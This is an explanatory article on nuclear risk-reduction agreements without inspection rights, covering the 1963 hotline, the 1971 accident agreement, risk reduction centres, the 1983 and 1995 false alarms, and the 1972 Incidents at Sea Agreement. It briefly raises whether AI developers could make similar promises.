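# Nuclear risk-reduction agreements without verification, and whether AI developers could use them

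## What an agreement without verification is

Since the late 1950s, nuclear-armed rivals have signed or announced agreements to lower the risk of war between them without giving either side a right to inspect the other. Some require governments to talk in a crisis. Others require them to warn each other of a missile launch or an accident, or to refrain from actions such as testing a weapon.

Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union show the difference inspection makes. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, under which both countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XI of the treaty, as published by the Arms Control Association, gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile bases and support sites. Each could make 20 short-notice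 visits a year at first, and 10 a year in the last five years of inspections. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one plant in the other country. The Americans were at Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled SS-20 missiles, and the Soviets were at Magna, Utah. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 American inspections over thirteen years, 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states, and 2,692 destroyed missiles.

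On 22 June 1973, fourteen years before the INF Treaty, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Its core is a promise that the two governments will consult at once if nuclear war begins to look possible. *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1973), in the United Nations Treaty Series, has eight short articles and contains nothing about inspectors, data or sites. A promise to talk in a future crisis gives inspectors no facility to visit, and neither government could establish before a crisis whether the other meant to keep it.

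### Verification and a state's own watching

Verification means using agreed procedures, such as inspections or data exchanges that the other side can check, to confirm that another party is keeping an agreement. The word "agreed" is important, and *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses it too. The paper divides verification into three phases, in which the parties monitor each other's activities, analyse what they have collected, and judge compliance. UNIDIR adds that the last phase is often political, since a government deciding whether a rival has cheated considers more than the data.

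A state can also observe another without its consent or help, using national technical means, which are the observing state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and intelligence. The arms control lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003) also includes reconnaissance aircraft and stations that listen for explosions under water and in the air. Because these sensors work from a distance, they need no permission but also miss a good deal.

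The distinction between the two is less clear when a treaty protects a state's own monitoring. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT I) of 1972, which capped long-range missiles, had no inspections. Compliance was to be checked by national technical means, such as satellites, and both sides promised not to interfere with them or hide things from them. Each side used its own satellites, but the shared rule against hiding made this a thin form of verification. The INF Treaty went further. Either side could ask to see a base for longer-range mobile missiles, and within six hours the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out, where they stayed until twelve hours after the request. The 1973 agreement has neither kind of clause.

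A confidence-building measure makes a rival's intentions or actions easier to read without limiting its weapons. Hotlines and advance notice of military exercises are the usual examples. According to Tulliu and Schmalberger, states use such measures because preparations for defence often look the same as preparations for attack, so a government that misreads them may strike first out of fear. A hotline involves nothing to inspect, but some confidence-building measures do include inspection. The Stockholm Document of 1986, a set of such measures for Europe, gave states no right to refuse inspection visits.

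### Three kinds of promise

A consultation duty is a promise to talk to the other party when a stated danger arises. The clearest example is Article IV of the 1973 agreement, which requires the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if relations appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict.

A notification duty is a promise to tell the other party about a specified event, before or after it happens. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents and misunderstandings, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (US State Department, 1971). Article 4 requires each to notify the other in advance of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

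Restraint is a promise not to do something a party is able to do. Article II of the 1973 agreement is a very general example, in which each side promises not to threaten or use force where this might endanger peace. India and Pakistan made a much narrower promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

One document can contain more than one of these kinds of promise, as the 1973 agreement does, but they differ in how easily the other side can detect a breach. A government knows without any inspector when it hasn't received an urgent call it was owed, though it may have to argue about whether the danger was grave enough to require one. Whether it can detect a missing notification depends on the event. Its warning radars will probably pick up an unannounced missile launched towards it. But Article 2 of the 1971 agreement also obliges each side to report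 an accident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war, and an accident deep inside a closed country might stay secret for years. Promises of restraint vary most. The bombing of a reactor can't be hidden, but a warhead that a president has promised to scrap can be kept in a bunker where no satellite will find it.

The word "consultation" has a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the duty just described. Article 7 of the 1971 agreement provides for talks about how the agreement is working and whether to amend it. These talks help maintain the agreement's other commitments, whereas in Article IV of the 1973 agreement consultation is itself the commitment.

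### Why states want inspection, and why they go without it

The official doctrine is that adequate and effective verification is essential to all arms limitation and disarmament agreements. This is the first of sixteen verification principles that the United Nations Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988 and the General Assembly endorsed the same year.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by how much oversight each provides. In the group with the most oversight, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. In the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. In the third, parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure. The fourth group has no oversight of any kind and is the largest, at nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

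Inspection discourages cheating, because a party that expects to be caught has less to gain. It also shortens the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other party, and so leaves the injured side some time to respond. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that weak monitoring tempts even a state that would rather comply, since it may cheat first for fear that its rival is already cheating. He notes that the argument for inspection assumes the parties either gain from cheating or trust each other very little. The argument is much weaker where breaking a promise would bring hardly any advantage.

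Baker looked at the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty (those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans) and found no known major failure in any of them. Their weaker predecessors did worse. For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their inspections. The value of a right to inspect therefore depends on how much it covers, and a narrow right can leave a state more confident than it should be.

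Inspection also has drawbacks, and the first is a loss of secrecy. A government that wins the right to enter its rival's bases has to open its own. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe the design of any such system as a trade between the access a state gains and the access it concedes. The trade can be uneven. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet side had declared 133 facilities and the American side 31. Stephen Steiner, the American representative on the treaty's commission, praised its "unparalleled intrusiveness" (*INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded*, *Disarmament Diplomacy*, 2001), but for a military planner that intrusiveness is also the problem. Baker's survey of the negotiations also found worries about commercial secrets, money, interrupted work and national sovereignty.

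Some promises do not need verification measures. A duty to consult leaves nothing to inspect. Rules of conduct between forces that meet each other are similar. If two navies agree not to aim their guns at each other's ships, the crew of each ship can see whether the other complies.

Verification also takes time to negotiate and set up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's history of the INF Treaty talks says the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. The treaty was signed fourteen months later and entered into force six months after that. The treaty's commission still had to settle how inspections would run, and by 2001 the parties had amended those procedures sixteen times. That was a quick case, with two willing leaders. States concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and Tulliu and Schmalberger's 2003 lexicon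 still lists the treaty's on-site inspection procedures as future work. By contrast, the 1971 agreement on accidents came out of a working group on the margins of the SALT negotiations and took effect on the day it was signed, a year before SALT I.

In a paper on arms control verification, UNIDIR gives the common-sense rule that the more states trust each other, the less they need to verify. Wan and colleagues conclude from their data that states have built inspection systems only when they had some mutual trust and felt highly vulnerable to each other. Both can be true, because rivals on very bad terms have the most reason to want inspectors but are the least willing to admit them. A promise to talk or to warn may then be the most they can get.

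Wan and colleagues call the absence of oversight a fragile political choice, and argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse once trust declines. Their count does not settle whether they are right, because it records what the parties wrote down and gives little information about how long they kept to it or what they would have done otherwise. Treaties with inspections have also ended. By Wan and colleagues' own account, the parties abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

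### What each side can still see

Parties to an agreement without verification can usually still watch each other by their own means, as they did before the agreement. According to Baker, the first American–Soviet treaties on nuclear arsenals relied largely on satellite images, and presumably on spies. States check the nuclear test bans mostly with distant sensors that detect sound waves and airborne particles from an explosion. Baker finds no clear violation of those bans.

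The INF Treaty, the most heavily inspected treaty of its time, ended up without inspections. Its thirteen-year inspection period ended on 31 May 2001, but its missile ban had no end date. For the treaty's last eighteen years, each side had to rely on what it could see for itself.

How much a state can check with its own sensors depends on what was promised. Sensors are good at detecting large physical events, such as a missile flight or a big explosion, but they are poor at counting objects under a roof and cannot show what a government intends to do in the next crisis. A state with few satellites also sees less than a state with many, and has to decide how far to believe what the better-equipped party tells it.

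A state whose own monitoring detects a breach may still be unable to convince anyone else, and better satellites would not solve this problem. Under the INF Treaty, the state could take the matter to a standing commission, and in the inspection years it could ask to visit a declared site. Without agreed procedures, it can only make an accusation, often based on sources it does not want to reveal, and the accused state can simply deny it. UNIDIR makes the same point about outer space, where states without an agreed way of finding facts may struggle to verify one another's claims.

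### The agreements in order of date

Governments and AI developers have turned to this history because they are beginning to make promises to one another about AI without an accepted way to inspect a rival's model training runs. In 2023, Baker thought that checks built into specialised chips might eventually provide one, but only after substantial research and with a first, incomplete inspection system to build on.

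| Date | Agreement or measure | Parties | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Nuclear test moratorium | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Restraint |
| 1963 | Hotline agreement | United States, Soviet Union | A channel for urgent messages |
| 1971 | Agreement on accidents and the risk of nuclear war | United States, Soviet Union | Notification |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | Restraint and notification |
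| 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | United States, Soviet Union | Consultation, with general restraint |
| 1988 | Agreement on notices of long-range missile launches | United States, Soviet Union | Notification |
| 1988 | Agreement not to attack nuclear installations | India, Pakistan | Restraint, with yearly lists of sites |
| 1991–92 | Presidential nuclear initiatives | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Restraint, which each side announced on its own |
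| 2005 | Agreement on notices of ballistic missile tests | India, Pakistan | Notification |
| 2024 | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | United States, China | Restraint |
| 2026 | AI incident channel | United States, China | A channel for reporting incidents |

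## Hotlines and accident notices: the 1963 and 1971 agreements

The Washington–Moscow hotline agreement of June 1963 was the first between the two superpowers to address dangers specific to nuclear weapons. It gave their leaders a way to exchange urgent messages but did not require them to send any. The 1971 agreement on accidents then required each side to report specified events. Two further agreements, in 1987 and 1988, added an office in each capital, staffed day and night, and a standard launch notice with a deadline.

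### The 1963 hotline

The idea was older than the Cuban missile crisis. According to the US State Department's account of the *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss the subject but reached no conclusive results. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both included better communications between heads of government in their plans for general and complete disarmament. The Soviet Union would not separate this proposal from the rest of its plan, and the two sides were not close to a disarmament treaty.

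During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy had no quick way to exchange private messages. Khrushchev's letters went first to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff had to translate and encrypt them before cabling them to Washington. His letter of 26 October, which hinted at a way out of the crisis, took about twelve hours to arrive in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow broadcast a second letter with harder terms over the radio, which was faster than any diplomatic channel.

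In December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on ways to reduce the risk of war, and argued that governments could adopt them one at a time. Once the hotline no longer depended on disarmament, the United States and the Soviet Union took six months to agree on it. They signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and it entered into force the same day.

The line joined two teletype terminals, machines that print out typed messages. Its main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each government promised to keep the link running continuously on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government.

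The hotline carried only written messages, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Writing gives translators time to get a message right, gives both leaders the same text to refer to, and makes improvised remarks less likely. Operators sent a test message every hour so they could find faults before a crisis.

The memorandum created a channel but did not require the two governments to consult or notify each other. The American working paper had argued against specifying in advance when leaders might use the line. It suggested keeping the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, and added that other uses would not make the line less effective.

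The hotline had its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. According to the State Department, the United States used it to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The declassified messages include an example from 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to make sure the right people knew. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that Moscow would act, by military means if necessary, unless Israel stopped fighting in Syria. Johnson still had to judge how serious the threat was.

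Washington and Moscow used the line again in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, a few months after they had signed the agreement on consultation. They had already agreed in 1971 to add two satellite circuits and more terminals in each country. In 1983 the US Defense Department recommended adding fax machines, which could carry maps and drawings as well as typed text, and the two governments reached a further agreement in 1984. They modernised the line again in 1988.

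### The 1971 agreement, article by article

One working group drafted the agreement on accidents, and a second dealt with improving the hotline. The two governments signed both resulting agreements on 30 September 1971. The agreement on accidents has nine short articles in the text published by the US State Department.

Under Article 1, each side undertakes to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each government therefore sets its own standard, and the other has no right to check whether the safeguards are adequate.

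Article 2 requires each side to immediately report any dangerous nuclear incident, whether accidental, unauthorised or unexplained. The side whose weapon is involved must also immediately try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

Under Article 3, each side must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something appears to be interfering with those systems or their communications. As in Article 2, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

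Article 4 required each side to give advance notice of missile launches towards the other, but only if the missiles would leave its own territory. It therefore did not apply to the many long-range missile tests that the Soviet Union flew to the Kamchatka peninsula, inside its own borders. It also did not specify how far in advance the notice had to come or what it had to contain.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in ways that are less likely to be misinterpreted. Either side may send or request information when it thinks this would help avert war, but the article does not oblige the other side to answer.

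Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. Less urgent messages may go by any route, including diplomatic channels. The only other substantive provisions are the review talks in Article 7 and the lack of an end date.

The weakest point in this design is that, under Articles 2 and 3, the government holding the information judges whether an event could lead to war and therefore requires a notice. That government may have good reasons to keep quiet, since a warhead accident is embarrassing and a fault in a warning system is a military secret. Article 3 is especially demanding because it requires a government that may be under attack to tell the suspected attacker what its sensors have detected. If its officers decide within minutes that the alarm is false, the danger has passed and they have little reason to report it.

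### How the duties became routine

The 1971 agreement created no office to handle its notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace how the two governments later set one up in each capital. In 1983 a working group started by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres through which the two countries would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, stay in close contact during a case of nuclear terrorism, and hold voluntary discussions of nuclear doctrine and forces. The Senate took up the idea in a resolution in 1984, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to expert talks at their Geneva summit in 1985. The two governments signed the agreement to create the centres on 15 September 1987.

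The agreement they signed was much narrower. It made the centres a secure line for sending the information that other agreements required. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the plan so that Congress would have less influence on negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point instead to CIA reports from the talks, where the American delegation suggested several wider roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

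The narrow version may have been more useful. The National Academies of Sciences had already judged in a 1987 report that such centres might work better for avoiding crises than for managing them. In a crisis, leaders want to communicate directly, and they already had the hotline for that. They lacked a channel for the routine messages that keep a missile test from being mistaken for an attack.

By contrast, Article 1 of the May 1988 agreement on launch notices covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. At least 24 hours beforehand, the launching side must send the planned date, launch area and impact area through the centres. Neither side has to decide whether a test is dangerous enough to report, and the other side's sensors will probably detect a launch made without notice.

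The military analyst Igor Korotchenko told the Russian state news agency TASS in February 2026 that early-warning crews who know about a launch in advance can simply track it, which lowers the risk that they mistake it for an attack. He was describing notices under New START, but the 1988 notices work the same way.

The American centre is in the State Department and its Russian counterpart is in the Defence Ministry. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, reports that a handful of officers are on duty at the American centre at any time. Its lines to Moscow run over both satellites and undersea cables, and it has two back-up sites. Staff translate incoming messages and send them to the agencies that need them. Every two hours, they and their Russian colleagues test the line to confirm that someone is at the other end.

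Traffic grew quickly. In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under two agreements, the INF Treaty and the launch agreement. By its tenth anniversary, a State Department official cited 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, some of them with other countries. New START alone later produced more than 25,000. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that these numbers do not prove that the centres made war less likely. But the two governments did make a habit of sending notices, and staff who handle messages every day are less likely to mislay an important one.

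### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The false alarm was especially dangerous because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and Soviet leaders feared that the United States might be able to destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike.

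Article 3 of the 1971 agreement was written for incidents much like this one. Yet Moscow kept the incident secret, and the outside world learned of it only years later. A Soviet lawyer could have argued that no notice was required, because Petrov had dismissed the alarm before it became a risk of war. But that reading would make the article almost useless, since a warning system's false alarms are either correctly dismissed or end in catastrophe, when notice would be too late.

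Petrov's judgement averted the danger, and a notice might not have helped much anyway. His superiors would have had to take the alarm to the Kremlin and get a reply from Washington within the half-hour or so that a missile takes to cross the Arctic. Washington would have replied that it had launched nothing, but an attacker would say the same. Launch notices could not have prevented this alarm either, because there was no launch to announce.

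Two months later the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 caused another scare. Some Soviet observers took its communications for signs of preparation for a real nuclear strike, and the Soviet Union raised its combat readiness. Advance notice could have helped more in this case, since there was a real event to explain. The American side proposed that the centres cover such exercises, among other subjects, but the Soviet side kept them out.

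Before launching a Black Brant XII research rocket in January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian Foreign Ministry through the established procedure. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry, so the early-warning crews did not know that a rocket was coming. When their system detected it, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, he and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable devices that link the leadership to its nuclear forces.

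Norway had given notice as it was supposed to, but the message was lost between two Russian ministries. A right of inspection would not have revealed this weakness beforehand. A notice has to reach the operator who will see the event on a screen and must decide what it is. The hotline memorandum had asked each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1995 the Russian leader learned of the rocket from his own warning system, whose operators had needed Norway's message.

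Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have delivered the Norwegian notice correctly. This is plausible because the centre is inside the Defence Ministry, so a message sent there would have skipped the step at which the notice was lost. But it is still a guess, because Norway had no arrangement to use the centre for its research rockets, and the centre would have had to pass the notice on to the warning crews. The two-hourly tests check the line between the capitals, not that last step. On the American side, launch notices from Moscow still have to pass between departments, because they arrive at the State Department and must be sent on to the Pentagon.

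The centres' best-known success came on 11 September 2001. The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, a higher state of alert, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut its military line to Moscow. Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, used the centre instead to tell the Russians of the new alert level, adding: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." No agreement on missile launches required this message, but he could send it because the centre was open and its staff knew how to reach their counterparts.

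Nobody can know how the Russian military would have interpreted the alert without that explanation. The attacks were televised worldwide, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call George W. Bush and offer help, so Moscow may have understood anyway. Gottemoeller and Zhukov themselves find little public evidence that the centres prevented accidental escalation. As a former Under Secretary of State for arms control, Gottemoeller is not a detached observer. But the message took little effort to send, and a misunderstanding could have been disastrous.

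### Whether the notices still work in 2026

The line between the centres stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but much of the traffic stopped the following year. Hammer reports that until March 2023 the American centre received more than 1,000 messages a year from Russia, nearly all of them under New START. Russia then suspended the treaty, leaving only occasional notices of ballistic missile launches. American officials expected the yearly total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. The centres continued their two-hourly exchanges, and a State Department official told Hammer that Moscow seemed to share the American view of the line's value.

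In February 2026, the month New START expired, CBS News reported that the United States and Russia had agreed to restore high-level military communications, suspended since late 2021 (*Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). These contacts between senior officers are separate from the centres.

The launch notices have continued since the treaty ended. РИА Новости's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said on 5 March that the launch agreement with the United States is working. In August the Russian Foreign Ministry repeated that it sends such notices to Washington on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Both outlets are Russian state media, but a source outside Russia, nonproliferation.eu's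 *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), also describes both countries as fulfilling their 1988 agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, adds that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notices and to nuclear crisis communication.

The evidence on the centres is less direct. Hammer visited in 2023, and the later statements concern the notices, not the centres. But the 1988 agreement routes launch notices through the centres, so it is reasonable to infer that the line is still open and that both sides still staff it. A bill before Congress, H.R. 8086, would write the American centre into law.

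China has no comparable agreement with the United States, and a dispute in July 2026 showed why a fixed deadline for notice is useful. On 6 July China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. It had notified several countries, but the State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the test and gave too little detail. In August the United States and forty other countries asked all states that launch long-range missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. They wanted each notice to include the class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned trajectory (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the statement and described his country's notices as a gesture of goodwill.

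A voluntary notice can still calm an early-warning crew if it arrives in time. But the sender decides each time how much to reveal and when, and the receiver can't treat silence as a breach. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary missile code, has a similar weakness. Its 145 subscribing states, which don't include China, are encouraged to give early notice but have no deadline for doing so.

Washington has also proposed launch notices and crisis communication among all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The State Department said in May 2026 that these efforts "have not yet gained consensus", according to the Congressional Research Service. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and announced that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

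## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft met each other at sea every day, and in May 1972 the two governments agreed on how their crews should behave. The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents on and over the High Seas, or Incidents at Sea Agreement, bans certain dangerous acts and requires advance notice of dangerous exercises. It also provides for the two navies to meet once a year to discuss what has gone wrong. Sean Lynn-Jones called it "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of his 1985 study in *International Security*.

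### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going fleet, and its ships began to meet American ones all over the world. Aircraft flew close past each other, ships bumped, and crews on both sides made threatening moves, such as aiming guns at a passing ship or flying at it as if on a bombing run. A captain who saw this had very little time to decide whether the attack was real.

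In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010), a study for the US Naval War College, reports that the ships suffered only dents and damaged guardrails. Griffiths thinks the collisions were probably accidents, because many Soviet captains had little experience handling ships at close quarters. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

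The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and the lack of political attention. Gorshkov and John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement on 25 May during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev in Moscow, where SALT I and the treaty on missile defences overshadowed it.

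The Soviet negotiators wanted to specify how close a ship or aircraft could come to the other side's forces, while the Americans wanted only general rules of conduct. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that it could raise the matter again. According to *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy 1991), a RAND study for the Pentagon, the Americans reasoned in later naval talks that the United States depended on moving freely at sea, and that lines drawn in the ocean would favour the weaker naval power. The same concern probably explains the American position in 1972.

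### What the agreement requires

The Federation of American Scientists summarises the rules as follows:

- Ships must take steps to avoid collisions, must not interfere with the other side's formations, and must avoid manoeuvres in areas of heavy traffic.
- A ship that is watching another must keep a safe distance.
- Ships that manoeuvre near each other must use accepted international signals.
- Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges.
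- Vessels must receive a warning when submarines are exercising near them.
- Aircraft commanders must use the greatest caution when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

The rule on formations matters most to aircraft carriers, which have to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land. A ship that cuts across their path can halt flights or cause a crash. The rule on lights protects the officers steering a ship at night, because a searchlight can blind them.

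Most of these promises call for restraint, but the agreement also requires each side to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two navies exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. A complaint can therefore go from one navy to the other without first becoming a dispute between foreign ministries.

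At the first yearly review meeting, in Washington in May 1973, the delegations agreed that the rules should extend to civilian ships. In a protocol of 22 May, each government promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military vessels.

### Why it needed no inspectors

Each banned act happened in front of the other party, so it was detected almost immediately. The crew of a harassed ship could photograph the offender and record the time and position, and their navy could bring this evidence to the next review. Submarine exercises are a partial exception, since a ship that isn't warned of one may never learn that it should have been.

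Either navy could also easily retaliate against harassment. A Soviet captain who cut across an American formation could expect an American captain to do the same to a Soviet one, and both crews would be in danger, so neither navy could gain much by breaking the agreement.

The crews may still disagree about whether an act broke a rule, because "safe distance" and "caution" are matters of judgement. In April 2016 the Americans photographed and filmed two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft making several low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. But Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained the same year that the agreement did not specify how close the two sides could come.

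In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, suggests that the time may have come for fixed distances in the air. Radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure, and aircraft no longer need to come close to a ship to watch it. He also notes that American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", and asks when a fast, low pass demonstrates such intent. The US Navy has continued to oppose fixed distances. General wording made the agreement possible in 1972, but it also left room for this argument, which was still unresolved 45 years later.

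### Whether incidents became rarer

American officials and historians report a clear fall in incidents but give few numbers. John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Winkler writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the number "dropped off substantially" during the agreement's first decade. Neither gives a yearly count. A Naval Historical Foundation review of Winkler's book (2018) mentions his list of more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, or roughly seven a year. Because the list starts in 1972, it can't show whether the agreement reduced incidents.

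These judgements also come from one side, since Lehman ran the US Navy and Winkler is a former officer in it. By setting rules, the agreement gave captains a reason to report behaviour they might earlier have ignored, so a simple count of reported incidents could understate the improvement.

Incidents might have declined somewhat even without the agreement. Winkler attributes the incidents of the 1960s to the growth of the Soviet navy and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together. American involvement in that war ended in 1973. Soviet captains presumably became better at handling their ships, and relations between the two governments were already improving when they signed. In October 1972, states also agreed on new international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which both navies adopted as their standard.

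The early 1980s are therefore a better test than the 1970s. Relations had worsened, and changes in American strategy brought the two fleets into closer contact. If good relations and distance alone had caused the earlier fall in incidents, the number should have risen again. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that behaviour remained correct and professional, with small exceptions. It also finds that the direct channel between the navies did more than ordinary diplomacy to change their behaviour.

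At a news conference in 1983, Lehman described how this worked. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". He said the Soviets had objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. These are still an American official's claims, but they link particular complaints to particular changes, which a drop in the total number of incidents can't do.

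### Meetings when relations were bad

Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in 1973, told his team not to boast, look down on their guests or show any interest in secrets. He wanted them to listen as much as they talked, and to admit that the Soviet side might sometimes be right. When the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way to Washington, Weinel falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this for frankness and told people that he trusted Weinel completely.

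The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 was the agreement's first major test, and Winkler judges that it passed. A harder test followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché. After two more incidents that month, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow in May.

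*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against delaying the review. If the Americans stayed away, the Soviet Union could claim that they had broken the agreement and that it had to be renegotiated. The Americans also had violations to complain about, and the review was the forum for seeking redress. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

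The meetings of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were plain but cordial. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the harassment then stopped. At the 1984 review the Soviet delegation discussed the episode openly and, in the view of one American admiral, did all it could to save the agreement. By then the agreement provided the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces, and officers used the meetings to raise other concerns.

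The meetings survived partly because the Soviet navy had its own reasons to value them. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviet officers liked having a direct relationship with the US Navy because it set them apart from their country's other services. The meetings were also private and dealt with ship handling, which both delegations understood. A State Department adviser who attended one after a serious incident was amazed at how frank and objective the officers were compared with diplomats.

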